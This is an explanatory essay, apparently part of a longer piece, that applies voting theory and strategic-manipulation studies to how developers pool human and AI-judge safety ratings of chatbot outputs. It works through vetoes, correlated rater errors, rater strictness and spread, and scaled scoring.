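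The damage depended on how heavily a method penalizes a low rank. In one experiment, Ianovski and colleagues drew ballots from the rankings of real skating judges, in an event with a clear best skater. Under the Borda count, it took about 50 judges to make a single manipulator harmless. Under methods where the drop in points to last place is far larger than any other, one judge in 100 could still keep the best skater from winning. Plurality was the safest method here, but it was usually the worst on welfare in the other experiments. Range voting wasn't among the 15 methods tested, but a manipulator with a range ballot can copy any Borda ballot and can also give 0 to several rivals at once, so there is no reason to think range voting is safer than Borda.

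*Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2012) reports more reassuring results. Its manipulators don't know the other ballots, only statistics about the electorate that a survey could provide. One experiment used ballots from the 2002 Irish election in Dublin West, with nine candidates, and set ten manipulators against 100 to 1,000 honest voters under the Borda count. The manipulators often got their candidate elected, but the honest voters lost at most a little over 3% of their welfare, measured by the winner's Borda score. In a second experiment with artificial voters, the manipulators' success rate reached 68%, with a welfare loss of about 4%.

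The losses are small because manipulators succeed most easily with a candidate who was already close to winning, and such a candidate is usually nearly as good as the honest winner. That protection weakens when manipulators are a large part of the panel. Lu and colleagues never let them exceed about a tenth of the voters, but in the three-rater example each rater is a third of the panel, and one with an outside reason to favour C could elect it. If Rater 2 submitted 0, 0 and 10 while the others reported their utilities, C would win with 16 points to 14 each for A and B, although it is by far the worst output.

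### Coalitions that agree on a rival

*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) compares the resistance to strategy and the efficiency of 54 voting methods in simulated elections with three candidates. The simulated voters are based on two surveys, two models in which voters prefer candidates with positions close to their own, and two standard models of random preferences. A method's resistance to strategy is the share of elections in which no group of voters could change its ballots to elect a candidate it prefers to the winner under honest voting. Its efficiency is the share in which honest voting elects the candidate with the highest total utility.

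Green-Armytage and colleagues found that instant-runoff and a variant that first checks for a Condorcet winner were among the methods most resistant to strategy. Most methods were very similar in efficiency, though a few, such as plurality, did poorly. They note that range voting is perfectly efficient under certain assumptions when voters are honest, but call it "highly vulnerable" to manipulation. If most methods are about equally good with honest voters, a large difference in vulnerability to strategy is a reason to prefer instant-runoff.

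However, the measure used by Green-Armytage and colleagues counts an election as vulnerable even if the manipulating group would have to be very large and its opponents could easily block it. It also treats harmless and disastrous changes of winner alike. They acknowledge this and list other measures that would account for the group's size or the utility lost. They don't calculate how good the winner is after a manipulation, so their results can't be compared with Smith's regrets for strategic voters.

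Durand, Mathieu and Noirie (2012), in *On the Manipulability of Voting Systems*, did calculate it, in an unusual setting. Their voters are 38 internet carriers, one per European country, which vote on the path a customer's connection should take across their networks. The customer pays a fixed price, which the carriers on the chosen path share equally. A carrier's utility for a path is its share of the price minus its own costs, or zero if the path doesn't cross its network. Durand and colleagues examined every pair of start and end points. Each pair had an average of about 10 or 21 possible paths, depending on the setup.

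Durand and colleagues define manipulation as an attempt to make a rival path beat the one that wins when every carrier is honest. Each carrier that would earn more from the rival than from the honest winner gives the rival the maximum score and gives the minimum to every other path that crosses its network, while the other carriers stay honest. The manipulation succeeds if the rival wins. When several rivals could win this way, they pick one at random to get the average result. They compared range voting with instant-runoff (under the name single transferable vote), using three models of what it costs to carry traffic between two countries. The percentages are the carriers' total profit as a share of the highest possible.

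| Cost of a link | Range, honest | Range, manipulated | Instant-runoff, honest | Instant-runoff, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same for all links | 100% | about 60% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Partly dependent on distance | 100% | about 35% | about 95% | about 90% |
| Proportional to distance | 100% | about 0% | about 80% | 60–70% |

These figures are shares of profit, unlike voter satisfaction efficiencies, so 0% means that the carriers together make no profit. In the main scenario, which uses the middle cost model and about 10 paths, some coalition could overturn the result for 96% of connections under range voting and for fewer than 20% under instant-runoff. Durand and colleagues also report the worst successful manipulation in each case, but the averages are a safer guide because the paper gives two conflicting worst-case figures for range voting with the middle cost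 model, a loss equal to 75% of the best possible profit and a profit of about 8%.

This result differs from Smith's, in which strategic voters did better under range voting than under any other method, because the two studies differ in who is strategic. In Smith's strategic elections everyone exaggerates, so the exaggerations partly cancel out. In the carriers' elections only one coalition exaggerates, always in favour of the same rival, and the other voters don't respond.

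They also differ in what counts as an honest ballot. Smith's honest voters stretch their scores to fill the scale, whereas the honest carriers report their actual profits on a scale that runs up to the customer's full payment. A carrier on a path with five members can earn at most a fifth of that payment, so its honest score is at most a fifth of the maximum, while a manipulator can report the full maximum. Range voting is 100% efficient with honest carriers because nobody stretches the scores, which is also why it is so easy to overturn. The honest carriers are like Raters 2 and 3 when those two simply report their utilities.

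Safety raters resemble the carriers more than Smith's voters in this respect. A rater who thinks three drafts deserve 7, 7 and 8 is supposed to write 7, 7 and 8, and a colleague who writes 0, 0 and 10 has ten times as much influence on whether the third draft beats the others. Rescaling everyone's scores to run from 0 to 10 before adding them up would remove that advantage when the panel is choosing among outputs. But it would also turn the first rater's ballot into 0, 0 and 10, which is the usual drawback of scaled scoring.

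The simulated coalitions are probably larger and better organised than any group of raters, because every carrier that stands to gain joins in and they all settle on the same rival path. That choice is all they need to coordinate, since a carrier that knows which path to support can work out its ballot alone. Under instant-runoff, a successful manipulation can be so hard to compute that Durand and colleagues could only bound how often one exists.

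### Polls that reflect what voters think

Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, drop the assumption that Smith's results depend on most. Before the election, their simulated voters take part in a poll that reflects their real opinions with a modest error. The voters fall into clusters with similar positions on the issues, as supporters of a party might. Most runs had six candidates and 101 voters, and the main results used 10,000 electorates.

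Taking the polls into account raised voter satisfaction efficiency under every method where voters gained by doing so. Under instant-runoff and a Condorcet method, voters didn't gain by it, and honest voting gave better results. Wolk and colleagues didn't report results for plain range voting. The Condorcet method and STAR voting produced the highest satisfaction. In STAR voting, voters score the candidates from 0 to 5, and the two with the highest totals go through to a runoff, where each ballot counts as one vote for the finalist it scores higher.

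Wolk and colleagues also measured how much voters stand to gain from strategy. They took a group of voters who wanted a different winner and switched their ballots to the strategic version one at a time, starting with the voter who had the most to gain, until the winner changed. The incentive was what the last voter to switch gained, as a percentage of the gap in utility between that voter's favourite and an average candidate. If the winner never changed, the incentive was zero. Averaged over all the elections, the strongest incentive was 14% under plurality, 10% under approval voting, 3% under instant-runoff and 2% under STAR. Under the Condorcet method, every strategy they tried backfired on average. The approval figure is the most relevant to range voting, since a fully strategic range ballot is an approval ballot. That figure is much closer to plurality's than to STAR's.

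Wolk directs an organisation that campaigns for some of these methods, which is a reason for caution about the finding that one of them performs best. Quinn built the underlying model before the campaign for STAR began in earnest, and had hoped that a different family of methods would do best.

The runoff does help against Rater 1's exaggeration. When Rater 1 submits 10, 0 and 0 and the others report their utilities, A and B have the highest totals and become the finalists. Raters 2 and 3 both score B above A, so B wins by two votes to one. Rater 1 cannot make A win with any set of scores, because the other two score A below both of its rivals. However, the runoff, like any majority vote, does not take into account how strongly each rater prefers one finalist to the other.

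Lehtinen (2008), in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, finds that strategic voting can be good for the electorate. Lehtinen simulated 2,001 voters and three candidates, with 2,000 elections for each set of assumptions. Each voter gets a noisy reading of the candidates' real support, uses it to estimate which pairs are likely to tie, and casts the ballot with the highest expected utility. Poundstone, in the passage reproduced in *Bayesian Regrets shown graphically*, drew the opposite conclusion from Smith's simulations, in which every method produced less regret with honest voters than with strategic ones.

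Approval voting usually elected the candidate with the highest total utility, whether voters were strategic or approved everyone above their own average. Ianovski and colleagues report that under plurality, strategy raised the share of elections won by the best candidate from about 35% to as much as 95%.

The gain comes from voters who are willing to compromise, because their strategic votes reflect some of the strength of preference that a plurality ballot can't record. Someone who likes their second choice nearly as much as their favourite is more willing to switch than someone who barely prefers it to the worst candidate. A candidate whom many people like well enough therefore gains many strategic votes and loses few. In one set of approval elections, about 87% of voters whose second choice was the broadly liked candidate approved their second choice, compared with 12% of those whose second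 choice was the least liked candidate.

For this to work, voters must be unsure enough about the result for their preferences to matter. When Lehtinen gave approval voters better information about one another, the best candidate won less often in some settings. This happened because many voters became convinced that their favourite had no chance and approved their second choice, however little they liked it. But plurality did much better when voters' information about one another included how strongly people felt about the candidates.

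Lehtinen didn't test range voting. But fully strategic range voters cast approval ballots, so the good results for strategic approval voting are evidence that range voting also does well when all voters are strategic and reasonably well informed. The results aren't evidence that strategy improves range voting, since honest range ballots already show strength of feeling. They also don't show the large lead that Smith found, because plurality came close to approval voting once its voters had good information and ignored second choices they hardly liked.

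When Lehtinen reduced the electorate to 21, approval voting elected the best candidate less often than in the large one, though strategy helped more clearly. The results were less favourable in Bassi's laboratory experiments, described by Ianovski and colleagues. Groups of five people voted for money on four candidates, using plurality, the Borda count or approval voting, and the total payoff was highest under plurality.

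## Is total rater satisfaction the right target for a safety judgement?

Nearly all the studies so far measure a voting method by how well off it leaves the voters. That makes sense in an election, where the voters have to live with the winner, and Smith treats the voters and the members of society as the same people. But safety raters are rarely the people at risk. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug, the user who takes it is the one harmed, and the raters may never hear about it.

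If output B in the three-rater example contained a dosing error that all three raters missed, its regret would still be 0, because the calculation counts only the raters' utilities. Smith's simulations with ignorant voters don't fix this, because those voters misjudge only how good a candidate is for themselves.

If the raters care about the users, their utilities already include the harm. Their scores are then three estimates of the same harm, and the accuracy of those estimates matters much more than the raters' satisfaction with the outcome.

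### Wishes and estimates

A safety score of 2 out of 10 can mean that the rater doesn't want the output released, or that the rater thinks it is likely to hurt someone. Maximizing total rater satisfaction is a plausible goal if scores express wishes, but if they estimate the risk of harm, the goal is to estimate that risk accurately. Bayesian regret, as Smith simulated it, measures only how well a voting method maximizes total satisfaction.

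*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) makes a similar distinction between two kinds of jury. A court jury is meant to reach the decision that any competent jury would reach. Some AI researchers propose "juries" whose members' preferences are meant to determine the outcome, so a different jury could legitimately reach another decision.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the uses of ratings further. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's judgements of its answers.)

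| Purpose of the ratings | Whom to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the developer's own standard to more cases | People who judge as the developer would | As error, which the developer may overrule |
| Find out a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Usually as error |
| Find out what a community thinks | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As part of the answer, so report the proportions |
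| Let the public decide | A random, representative group | As a dispute to settle fairly, perhaps by majority rule |

The correctness of a dose is a question of fact. For Coyne, the community's views determine whether it is offensive to repeat words from popular songs. The public should decide whether a chatbot takes a stance on who won the 2020 US election, even though who won is a matter of fact. Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for such different questions. A single safety score from 0 to 10 mixes them, so a 4 could reflect a doubtful dose or a tasteless joke.

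The purpose also determines which raters a developer can reasonably exclude. When OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, it set a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with its own researchers. That cut-off suits the first purpose in the table but would defeat the last two.

Coyne thinks a yes-or-no majority is usually enough for questions of fact. This is poor advice for many safety decisions, because they depend on how likely harm is, not just on whether its probability exceeds 50%. A 10% chance of serious harm can be a good reason to withhold an answer that most raters consider harmless.

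Adding up scores is also not always the best way to find a fact, because the right way to pool judgements depends on how the errors arise. Smith mentions a model in which one candidate is the best and each voter gets each head-to-head comparison right with the same probability, above one half, independently of the others. In that model, a Condorcet method picks the candidate most likely to be the best.

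### When the average is the best estimate

Suppose an output's true safety is θ, and each rater reports θ plus an error. The errors are independent, average zero and follow a normal distribution with variance σ². The probability of getting the scores x₁, …, xₙ is then proportional to

exp(−Σ (xᵢ − θ)² / 2σ²)

The most likely value of θ is the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to the scores, which is their average. The error in this average has variance σ²/n. If σ² is 4, a single rater is typically off by about 2 points, while the average of ten raters has variance 0.4 and is typically off by about 0.6.

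This is a good reason to average safety ratings, but it has nothing to do with Bayesian regret. The argument also depends on assumptions about the errors. If some raters are more accurate than others, each rater's score should be weighted in proportion to that rater's 1/σ². If the errors aren't normal, the average is still right in the long run, but another estimate may be closer.

If raters' errors don't average to zero, adding more raters won't remove the bias. On a scale that stops at 10, raters can only underestimate a perfectly safe output, so its average will be too low. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a more worrying bias, in which less consistent annotators tended to rate the material as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. A panel with more of these annotators would therefore tend to judge the same outputs safer.

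### Errors that raters share

Raters may also make the same mistake. They may all lack the chemistry to recognise a dangerous recipe, or a confident tone may reassure all of them. Let ρ be the correlation between any two raters' errors. The variance of the sum of n scores then consists of n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

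With ten raters (n = 10), an error variance of σ² = 4 for each and a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between their errors, the variance of the average is 4 × (0.3 + 0.07) = 1.48, compared with 0.4 if the errors were independent. The average is typically off by 1.2 points rather than 0.6. Adding raters hardly helps, because the variance can never fall below ρσ², 1.2 here. Ten such raters give the same accuracy as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), or about 2.7, independent ones, and no number of them can match more than 1/ρ, about 3.3.

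A developer can't detect this problem from the scores alone, because an error common to all the raters moves their scores together and adds nothing to the spread between them. In the example, the variance among the ten scores would be about σ²(1 − ρ) = 2.8. A developer who used that spread to estimate the uncertainty of the average would get about 0.5 points, less than half the true figure.

Researchers have measured such correlations mostly in AI models that act as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges choose the better of two answers. On comparisons from a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the average correlation was 0.27, close to the 0.3 in the example, and the ten judges provided as much evidence as 2.95 independent ones. Three stronger models from different companies had a correlation of 0.60 on the same comparisons and provided only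 as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges.

Agreement among such judges is weak evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched what most of 100 people had said. On the main dataset, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

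People do better, at least on this task. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, which implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. This is a rough estimate because it treats all annotators as interchangeable. At a correlation of 0.1, the variance in the example would be 0.76, still nearly twice the figure for independent errors. To find errors that raters share, a developer needs some outputs whose true safety is already known. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for this.

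### The 77 face-recognition programs

Smith gives an example in which adding up reports is a reasonable way to find a fact. Seventy-seven independent programs try to identify a face in a video image as one of 100 people. Each program reports a log-likelihood for each person, the logarithm of how probable the image would be if that person were in it. The answer is the person with the highest total. The method works because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, which is the correct way to combine independent evidence.

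These reports have no upper limit, unlike the scores in range voting. Suppose that nine raters each have evidence that favours "safe" by 2 to 1, and a tenth has evidence that favours "dangerous" by 1,000 to 1. Together the nine favour "safe" by 2⁹, or 512, to 1, but the combined evidence from all ten favours "dangerous" by about 2 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 10, the tenth rater can't express evidence that strong.

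But unlimited reports also let a careless or dishonest rater decide everything. Smith requires a common procedure to generate all 7,700 log-likelihoods from each program's recorded past performance, so no program chooses its own numbers. Human safety ratings don't meet this requirement. A rater who gives a 0 may have found a clear hazard or just dislike the answer, and a developer without a record of that rater's past warnings can't tell how much evidence the 0 provides.

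### Nine raters see nothing and one sees a hazard

Suppose nine raters give an output a 9, and the tenth, who has noticed a real hazard, gives it a 0. The average is 8.1, so the output passes a threshold of 7. Whether that is a mistake depends on how likely the output is to be dangerous, and on how bad it would be to approve a dangerous output or reject a safe one.

Let p be the probability that the output is dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous output and W the loss from withholding a safe one. Releasing has an expected loss of pL, and withholding has an expected loss of (1 − p)W. Releasing is better when

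p < W / (W + L)

If releasing a dangerous output is 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the developer should release only when p is below 1%. The decision therefore requires a judgement about how bad each error is, as well as an accurate estimate of safety.

Calculating p from the scores requires knowing how often raters notice hazards. Suppose 5% of outputs have hard-to-spot dangers. Each rater notices the danger in 30% of these outputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones, independently of the other raters. Raters who judge an output dangerous give it a 0, and the rest give it a 9. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities for a panel of ten.

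| Raters giving 0 | Chance of danger | Mean | Lowest score | Second-lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 6.5% | 8.1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 75% | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 99% | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |

A single warning raises the chance of danger from 0.16% to 6.5%, well above the 1% limit. With two warnings the output is probably dangerous, but its mean score of 7.2 still passes. Raising the passing mean to 8.5 would block it, but would also block an output that all ten raters scored 8.

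If the hazard were easy to see, so that each rater noticed it 80% of the time, nine raters would almost never all miss it, and the same nine high scores and single 0 would put the chance of danger at about 0.0002%. The nine high scores are also weaker evidence of safety if the raters share a blind spot, because they would then all miss the same hazard.

A majority can outvote the one person who can see the problem. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a system of AI agents playing medical specialists and judging whether the ventricles in a brain scan were enlarged. The radiology agent correctly said they were, but the cardiology and internal medicine agents said they were normal. The coordinating agent acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant but went with the majority.

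### Vetoes and low percentiles

Under a veto, an output is judged by its lowest score, so any one rater can block it. A less strict version uses a low percentile, such as the second-lowest of ten scores, so two raters are needed to block an output. The next table gives the expected loss per 100 outputs under the same assumptions, where withholding one safe output counts as a loss of 1. In the last column, one of the ten raters gives everything a 0.

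| Rule for release | Ten ordinary raters | Nine ordinary raters and one who always gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at least 7 | 189 | 97 |
| Second-lowest score at least 7 | 74 | 28 |
| Lowest score at least 7 (veto) | 23 | 95 |
| Never release anything | 95 | 95 |

With ten ordinary raters, the veto is by far the best of these rules. Averaging is worse than never releasing anything, because it lets through 38% of the dangerous outputs. But if one of the ten always gives a 0, the veto blocks every output. Using the second-lowest score then works best, because it ignores that 0 and in effect gives each of the other nine raters a veto.

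The case against a veto is that it gives this power to every rater, however strict. The strictest of the psychiatrists who rated mental-health answers would have blocked nearly all the answers for not marking the chatbot's limits clearly enough. A strategic rater can block an output by giving it a 0, without knowing anything about the other scores. A veto also blocks more safe outputs as the panel grows. If each rater independently flags 1% of safe outputs by mistake, ten raters block about 10% of safe outputs and 100 raters block about 63%.

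*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) proposes something close to a veto for groups of raters. Its method infers rules that predict which outputs each demographic group will call unsafe. Most groups had rules that picked out outputs the majority had labelled safe. Adding those rules to the majority's makes the combined policy cover outputs flagged by any group. This gives a single eccentric rater less power than an individual veto does, but the policy can only become stricter as groups are added.

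A lone warning could instead prompt the developer to ask the rater for a reason and have someone with the right expertise check it. This does much less harm than always believing the warning or always ignoring it. It also makes a strategic 0 less useful, because the rater has to point to a hazard that someone else can confirm.

### A compromise that nobody holds

Averaging and warnings both make sense when there is a fact to find. Jafari and colleagues argue that their three psychiatrists were not disagreeing about a fact. In interviews, one said the first question was always whether an answer could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would lead a person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could drive people away. The third put cultural context first. Jafari and colleagues consider all three approaches legitimate, and object that the average score corresponds to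 none of them.

Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it affects which mistakes a system makes and who suffers from them. A chatbot that is too quick to end a conversation and refer people elsewhere may fail those who have no other support, while one that is too slow may fail people in a crisis. They doubt that more discussion among the experts would help, because someone would have to give up a defensible position.

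Ratings of offensive language can split in a similar way. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, describe a joke about Donald Trump and fake news that six people rated on a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 2 (offensive). Three gave it a 0 and three a 2. The average is 1, a rating that nobody chose. Zhang and Çöltekin propose an "opposition index" to identify such cases:

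2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

The joke scores 1, the maximum. A post that all six people rated 1 would have the same average but an index of 0.

An average view that nobody holds isn't always a problem. If the raters are estimating a risk, the best estimate may well be a number that none of them gave. If they are choosing among outputs, the winner is an output that every rater has scored, and it may be a compromise they can all accept. The objection is much stronger when a developer averages conflicting values to judge a single output. If half the raters give it a 0 and half give it a 10, the average is 5, even though none of them considers the output moderately safe.

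*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of labels for hateful and offensive posts, argues that averaging presents a value judgement as a fact. It suggests that models trained on averaged labels become overconfident about the cases where confidence is least justified. It offers this only as a hypothesis for safety ratings, and it acknowledges that with three raters per post, a difference in values looks the same as a misreading. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues more broadly that majority votes typically let a Western, white and male perspective overwrite the experience of other groups.

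The obvious reply is that the developer must still either release the output or withhold it, and withholding it also favours some raters over others. A veto favours the strictest rater and a majority vote favours the larger camp, so these rules, like averaging, impose a policy on people who reject it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that real conflicts of value should remain visible, but that doesn't settle whether to release the output.

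The reply justifies having a rule, but not throwing away everything except the average before applying it. Jafari and colleagues recommend using strong disagreement as a signal for human review or more cautious behaviour. They also suggest asking experts to declare their approach before they start rating, so that the developer of a crisis line, for example, can give more weight to the experts whose approach suits it. This is harder for the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, who can't know whether the next user will be curious or in danger. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), commercial pressure favours one consistent set of answers for everyone, unless institutions commit to preserving differences.

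*Position* (2026) argues that AI should follow people's aspirations rather than their flaws. It would set a floor that no one's preferences can override and allow for different values only above it. This fits the distinction between facts and wishes fairly well. A developer could use estimates of harm to enforce the floor, then add up preferences to choose among the outputs that clear it. But someone must still decide where the floor is and which outputs fall below it. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm, where a floor matters most, than about those on attention-deficit disorder.

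## What do differing standards do to a sum of scores?

The psychiatrists who rated mental-health answers applied different standards, and other panels of safety raters probably do too. This can distort a pooled score, depending on how the standards differ and how the developer uses the total.

### Two numbers for each rater

Suppose each rater privately assesses an output's safety as u, in units that are the same for everyone, and then writes down

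score = a × u + b

The number b represents strictness, and is low for a strict rater and high for a lenient one. The number a represents spread, so a rater with a = 2 turns a one-point difference into two points. Suppose two raters agree that one output is a 5 and another a 6. The first rater, with a = 1 and b = 0, writes 5 and 6, while the second, with a = 3 and b = −10, writes 5 and 8.

Researchers often describe rating scales this way. Mishra and colleagues mention models with only a shift for each rater and models with both a shift and a stretch, but warn that people often use scales in more complicated ways. One complication is that the scale has ends. Suppose a lenient rater with b = 3 assesses two outputs at 6 and 9. The shift would raise the scores to 9 and 12, but the scale stops at 10, so the rater gives 9 and 10. The gap shrinks from three points to one, so the rater's leniency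 has also reduced their spread.

### When strictness cancels

If n raters score every output, the total for output A is

total(A) = Σ aⱼ × uⱼ(A) + Σ bⱼ

where j runs over the raters. The second sum is the same for every output, so it disappears when the developer compares two of them:

total(A) − total(B) = Σ aⱼ × (uⱼ(A) − uⱼ(B))

A rater who is stricter by the same amount on every output lowers all the totals equally, so this strictness doesn't affect a choice among outputs that the whole panel has scored. Smith likewise notes that in an election, adding the same number to every score on a ballot makes no difference to the voter.

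This no longer works if different people score different outputs. Suppose everyone agrees that A is a 6 and B is a 7. If a lenient rater with b = 2 scores only A and a strict rater with b = −2 scores only B, then A gets an 8 and B gets a 5.

Using more raters reduces the problem. If strictness varies between raters with a standard deviation of τ, and each output gets its own n randomly chosen raters, strictness alone makes the difference between two averages vary with a standard deviation of

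τ × √(2/n)

If rater strictness has a standard deviation of τ = 1 point and three separate raters score each output, differences in strictness alone give the gap between two outputs' average scores a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. If strictness is normally distributed and one output is really half a point safer than the other, the less safe one will get the higher average about 27% of the time. With 65 raters per output, the standard deviation of the gap is below 0.2 points.

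*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. Its own dataset, of conversations between people and a chatbot, has far more. All 123 raters judged every conversation in one set of 350, so differences in strictness affect all those conversations alike. In another set of 990, each of 173 raters judged only some of the conversations, but each conversation still received 60 to 70 ratings.

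A solution that requires less work is to have the same few people score all the outputs in a comparison, even if others score the next batch. Yuan and colleagues' reviewers did this when they scored two models' answers to the same prompt.

When a single output is judged against a threshold, there is no second score to subtract, so the raters' strictness doesn't cancel out. If the average b on a panel is −0.5, a threshold of 7 works like a threshold of 7.5. The three psychiatrists rated how clearly answers marked the chatbot's limits, and their average scores were 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13, for a panel average of 3.16. Replacing the strictest psychiatrist with a rater as lenient as the first would have raised the panel average to 3.73. With a threshold of 3.5, a typical answer would fail with the original panel and pass with the more lenient one.

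A larger panel makes the average strictness more stable, so a new panel from the same pool will give similar results. But if the whole pool is too lenient for the threshold the developer has chosen, adding more raters from it won't help.

### Spread works like extra votes

Spread doesn't cancel, even when every rater scores every output. The formula for the difference between two totals multiplies each rater's opinion by their a, so a acts as a voting weight.

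| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Rater 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 18 |

B wins although two of the three raters prefer A, because Rater 3's ten-point gap is larger than the other two raters' two-point gaps combined.

That result is right if all three raters have a = 1. Rater 3 then sees a very large difference, perhaps because A contains a danger that the others missed, and B has the higher total utility. But if Rater 3 has a = 5, Rater 3's assessments of A and B differ by only two points, and A should win by two points in total. The developer can't tell from this table which case holds, because a and u affect the scores only through their product.

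The raters' scores for other outputs may help us estimate each rater's standard. Someone who gives nearly everything a 0 or a 10 probably has a large value of *a*. Statistical corrections rely on such patterns. For example, *Rating the Raters* (2026) fits a model with a severity term for each person who rated hate speech.

How much do unequal spreads matter? In a simple model, there are two outputs and a great many raters, whose preferences are independent and random. Each rater's spread is unrelated to what they prefer. The efficiency of adding up the scores, measured as voter satisfaction efficiency, is then

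mean(a) / √mean(a²)

Efficiency is 100% if all raters have the same spread, and 89% if half of them have three times the spread of the other half. One half's spread would have to be about six times the other's before efficiency fell to the 81.65% that Weber found for a straight majority vote. Scores with quite unequal spreads can therefore be better than votes that don't record strength of preference.

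There are two reasons not to rely too much on this result. First, the raters who use the ends of the scale may share an opinion, for example if the people most worried about a type of harm tend to give it 0s. Their extra weight then pushes the sum in one direction. Second, on a panel of three, a single rater with a large spread can decide the outcome, as in the table.

### What a 6 means

In restating the case for range voting in 2023, Smith addressed the common worry that a 6 may mean different things to different voters. He answered that a score's only meaning is its effect on who wins, which is exactly the same for everyone. A 6 adds six points to a candidate's total, whoever writes it. Voters don't need to know what others mean by a 6 to decide how to vote.

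This is a good answer for elections. The totals only have to identify a winner, not measure how good the winner is. All voters score the same candidates within the same limits, and those who use only the middle of the scale choose to give up some influence.

Treating a score purely as a way to influence the decision doesn't work for a scale that is supposed to report how safe something is. If raters who treat scores this way know that an output passes with an average of 7, they will give a 10 to any output they want released and a 0 to any other. An average of 7 would then mean that 70% of the raters wanted to release the output, not that its safety level was 7. Raters also may not know whether the developer will use their scores to choose an output, apply a threshold or train a model, in which case they can't work out what effect a 6 has.

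Developers can instead try to define each score in words. The psychiatrists had such definitions while they rated. On the scale for marking limits, a 2 was for an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 was for one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. Yet in 163 of the 170 cases where the most lenient psychiatrist gave an answer a 4, the strictest gave it a 2, according to Jafari and colleagues.

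### What scaled scoring removes and what it loses

Scaled scoring removes both a and b:

10 × (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score) = 10 × (u − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u)

Each subtraction cancels b, and the division cancels a.

But scaling also gives every rater a new spread, equal to 10 divided by the difference between their highest and lowest assessments. In the example above, Raters 1 and 2 would give A a 10 and B a 0, Rater 3 would do the reverse, and A would win by 20 to 10. Scaling would correct the scores if Rater 3 had exaggerated a slight preference, but if Rater 3 had seen a real danger in A, it would let Raters 1 and 2 outvote that warning even though their own preferences were slight.

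Scaling distorts the result only if the raters' assessments cover different ranges, and those ranges depend on which other outputs are on the ballot. Suppose the panel also scores an output C so dangerous that all three raters give it a 0.

| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2, each | 10 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total of scaled scores | 20 | 23.3 | 0 |

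Now B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B and nobody wants C. Before C was added, the raw scores of Raters 1 and 2 spanned two points and Rater 3's spanned ten. With C, the ranges are six and ten, so scaling distorts the comparison less. Without scaling, B wins by 18 to 12 whether or not C is included.

Scaling also gives odd results for a rater who sees few differences between answers. The strictest psychiatrist gave nearly every answer a 2 for marking limits. If this rater gives every answer in a batch a 2, the formula divides by zero, and the developer has to leave the rater out. If one answer gets a 3 and the rest get 2s, scaling turns the 3 into a 10 and the 2s into 0s. The rater, who had almost no influence on the raw total, then has as much as anyone else because of a one-point difference.

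### The case of two outputs

With only two outputs, every scaled ballot is either 10 and 0 or 0 and 10, unless the rater has no preference. Adding up the ballots is then the same as a majority vote. Strategic ballots on two outputs have the same scores as scaled ones.

That is why range voting only tied with the other standard methods in Smith's two-candidate elections. Whether voters were honest or strategic, these methods all had a regret of 0.142 with 20 voters and random utilities, and 0.094 with 50 voters and two issues. A random winner had a regret of 0.729 in the first setting and 0.489 in the second, so the methods' efficiency was about 81% in both.

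Letting one randomly chosen voter decide for all 20 gives a regret of 0.562, or an efficiency of 23%. For a choice between two outputs, the number of people the developer asks matters much more than which standard method the developer uses to count their answers.

Developers often ask people to compare two outputs. In the usual method of training on human feedback, as Jafari and colleagues describe it, a reward model learns from these choices. The regret results give no reason to replace the question "which is better?" with two scores for such pairs. Unscaled scores could still beat a majority vote if the raters' spreads were similar enough, but the simulations don't test this because their range voters always scale their scores.

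Range voting regains its advantage when there are more outputs. Smith notes that if each rater compares every possible pair and the developer counts how often each output is preferred, the result is a Borda count. With five candidates, the Borda count had at least about twice the regret of range voting, whether voters were honest or strategic.

### Experts and crowds

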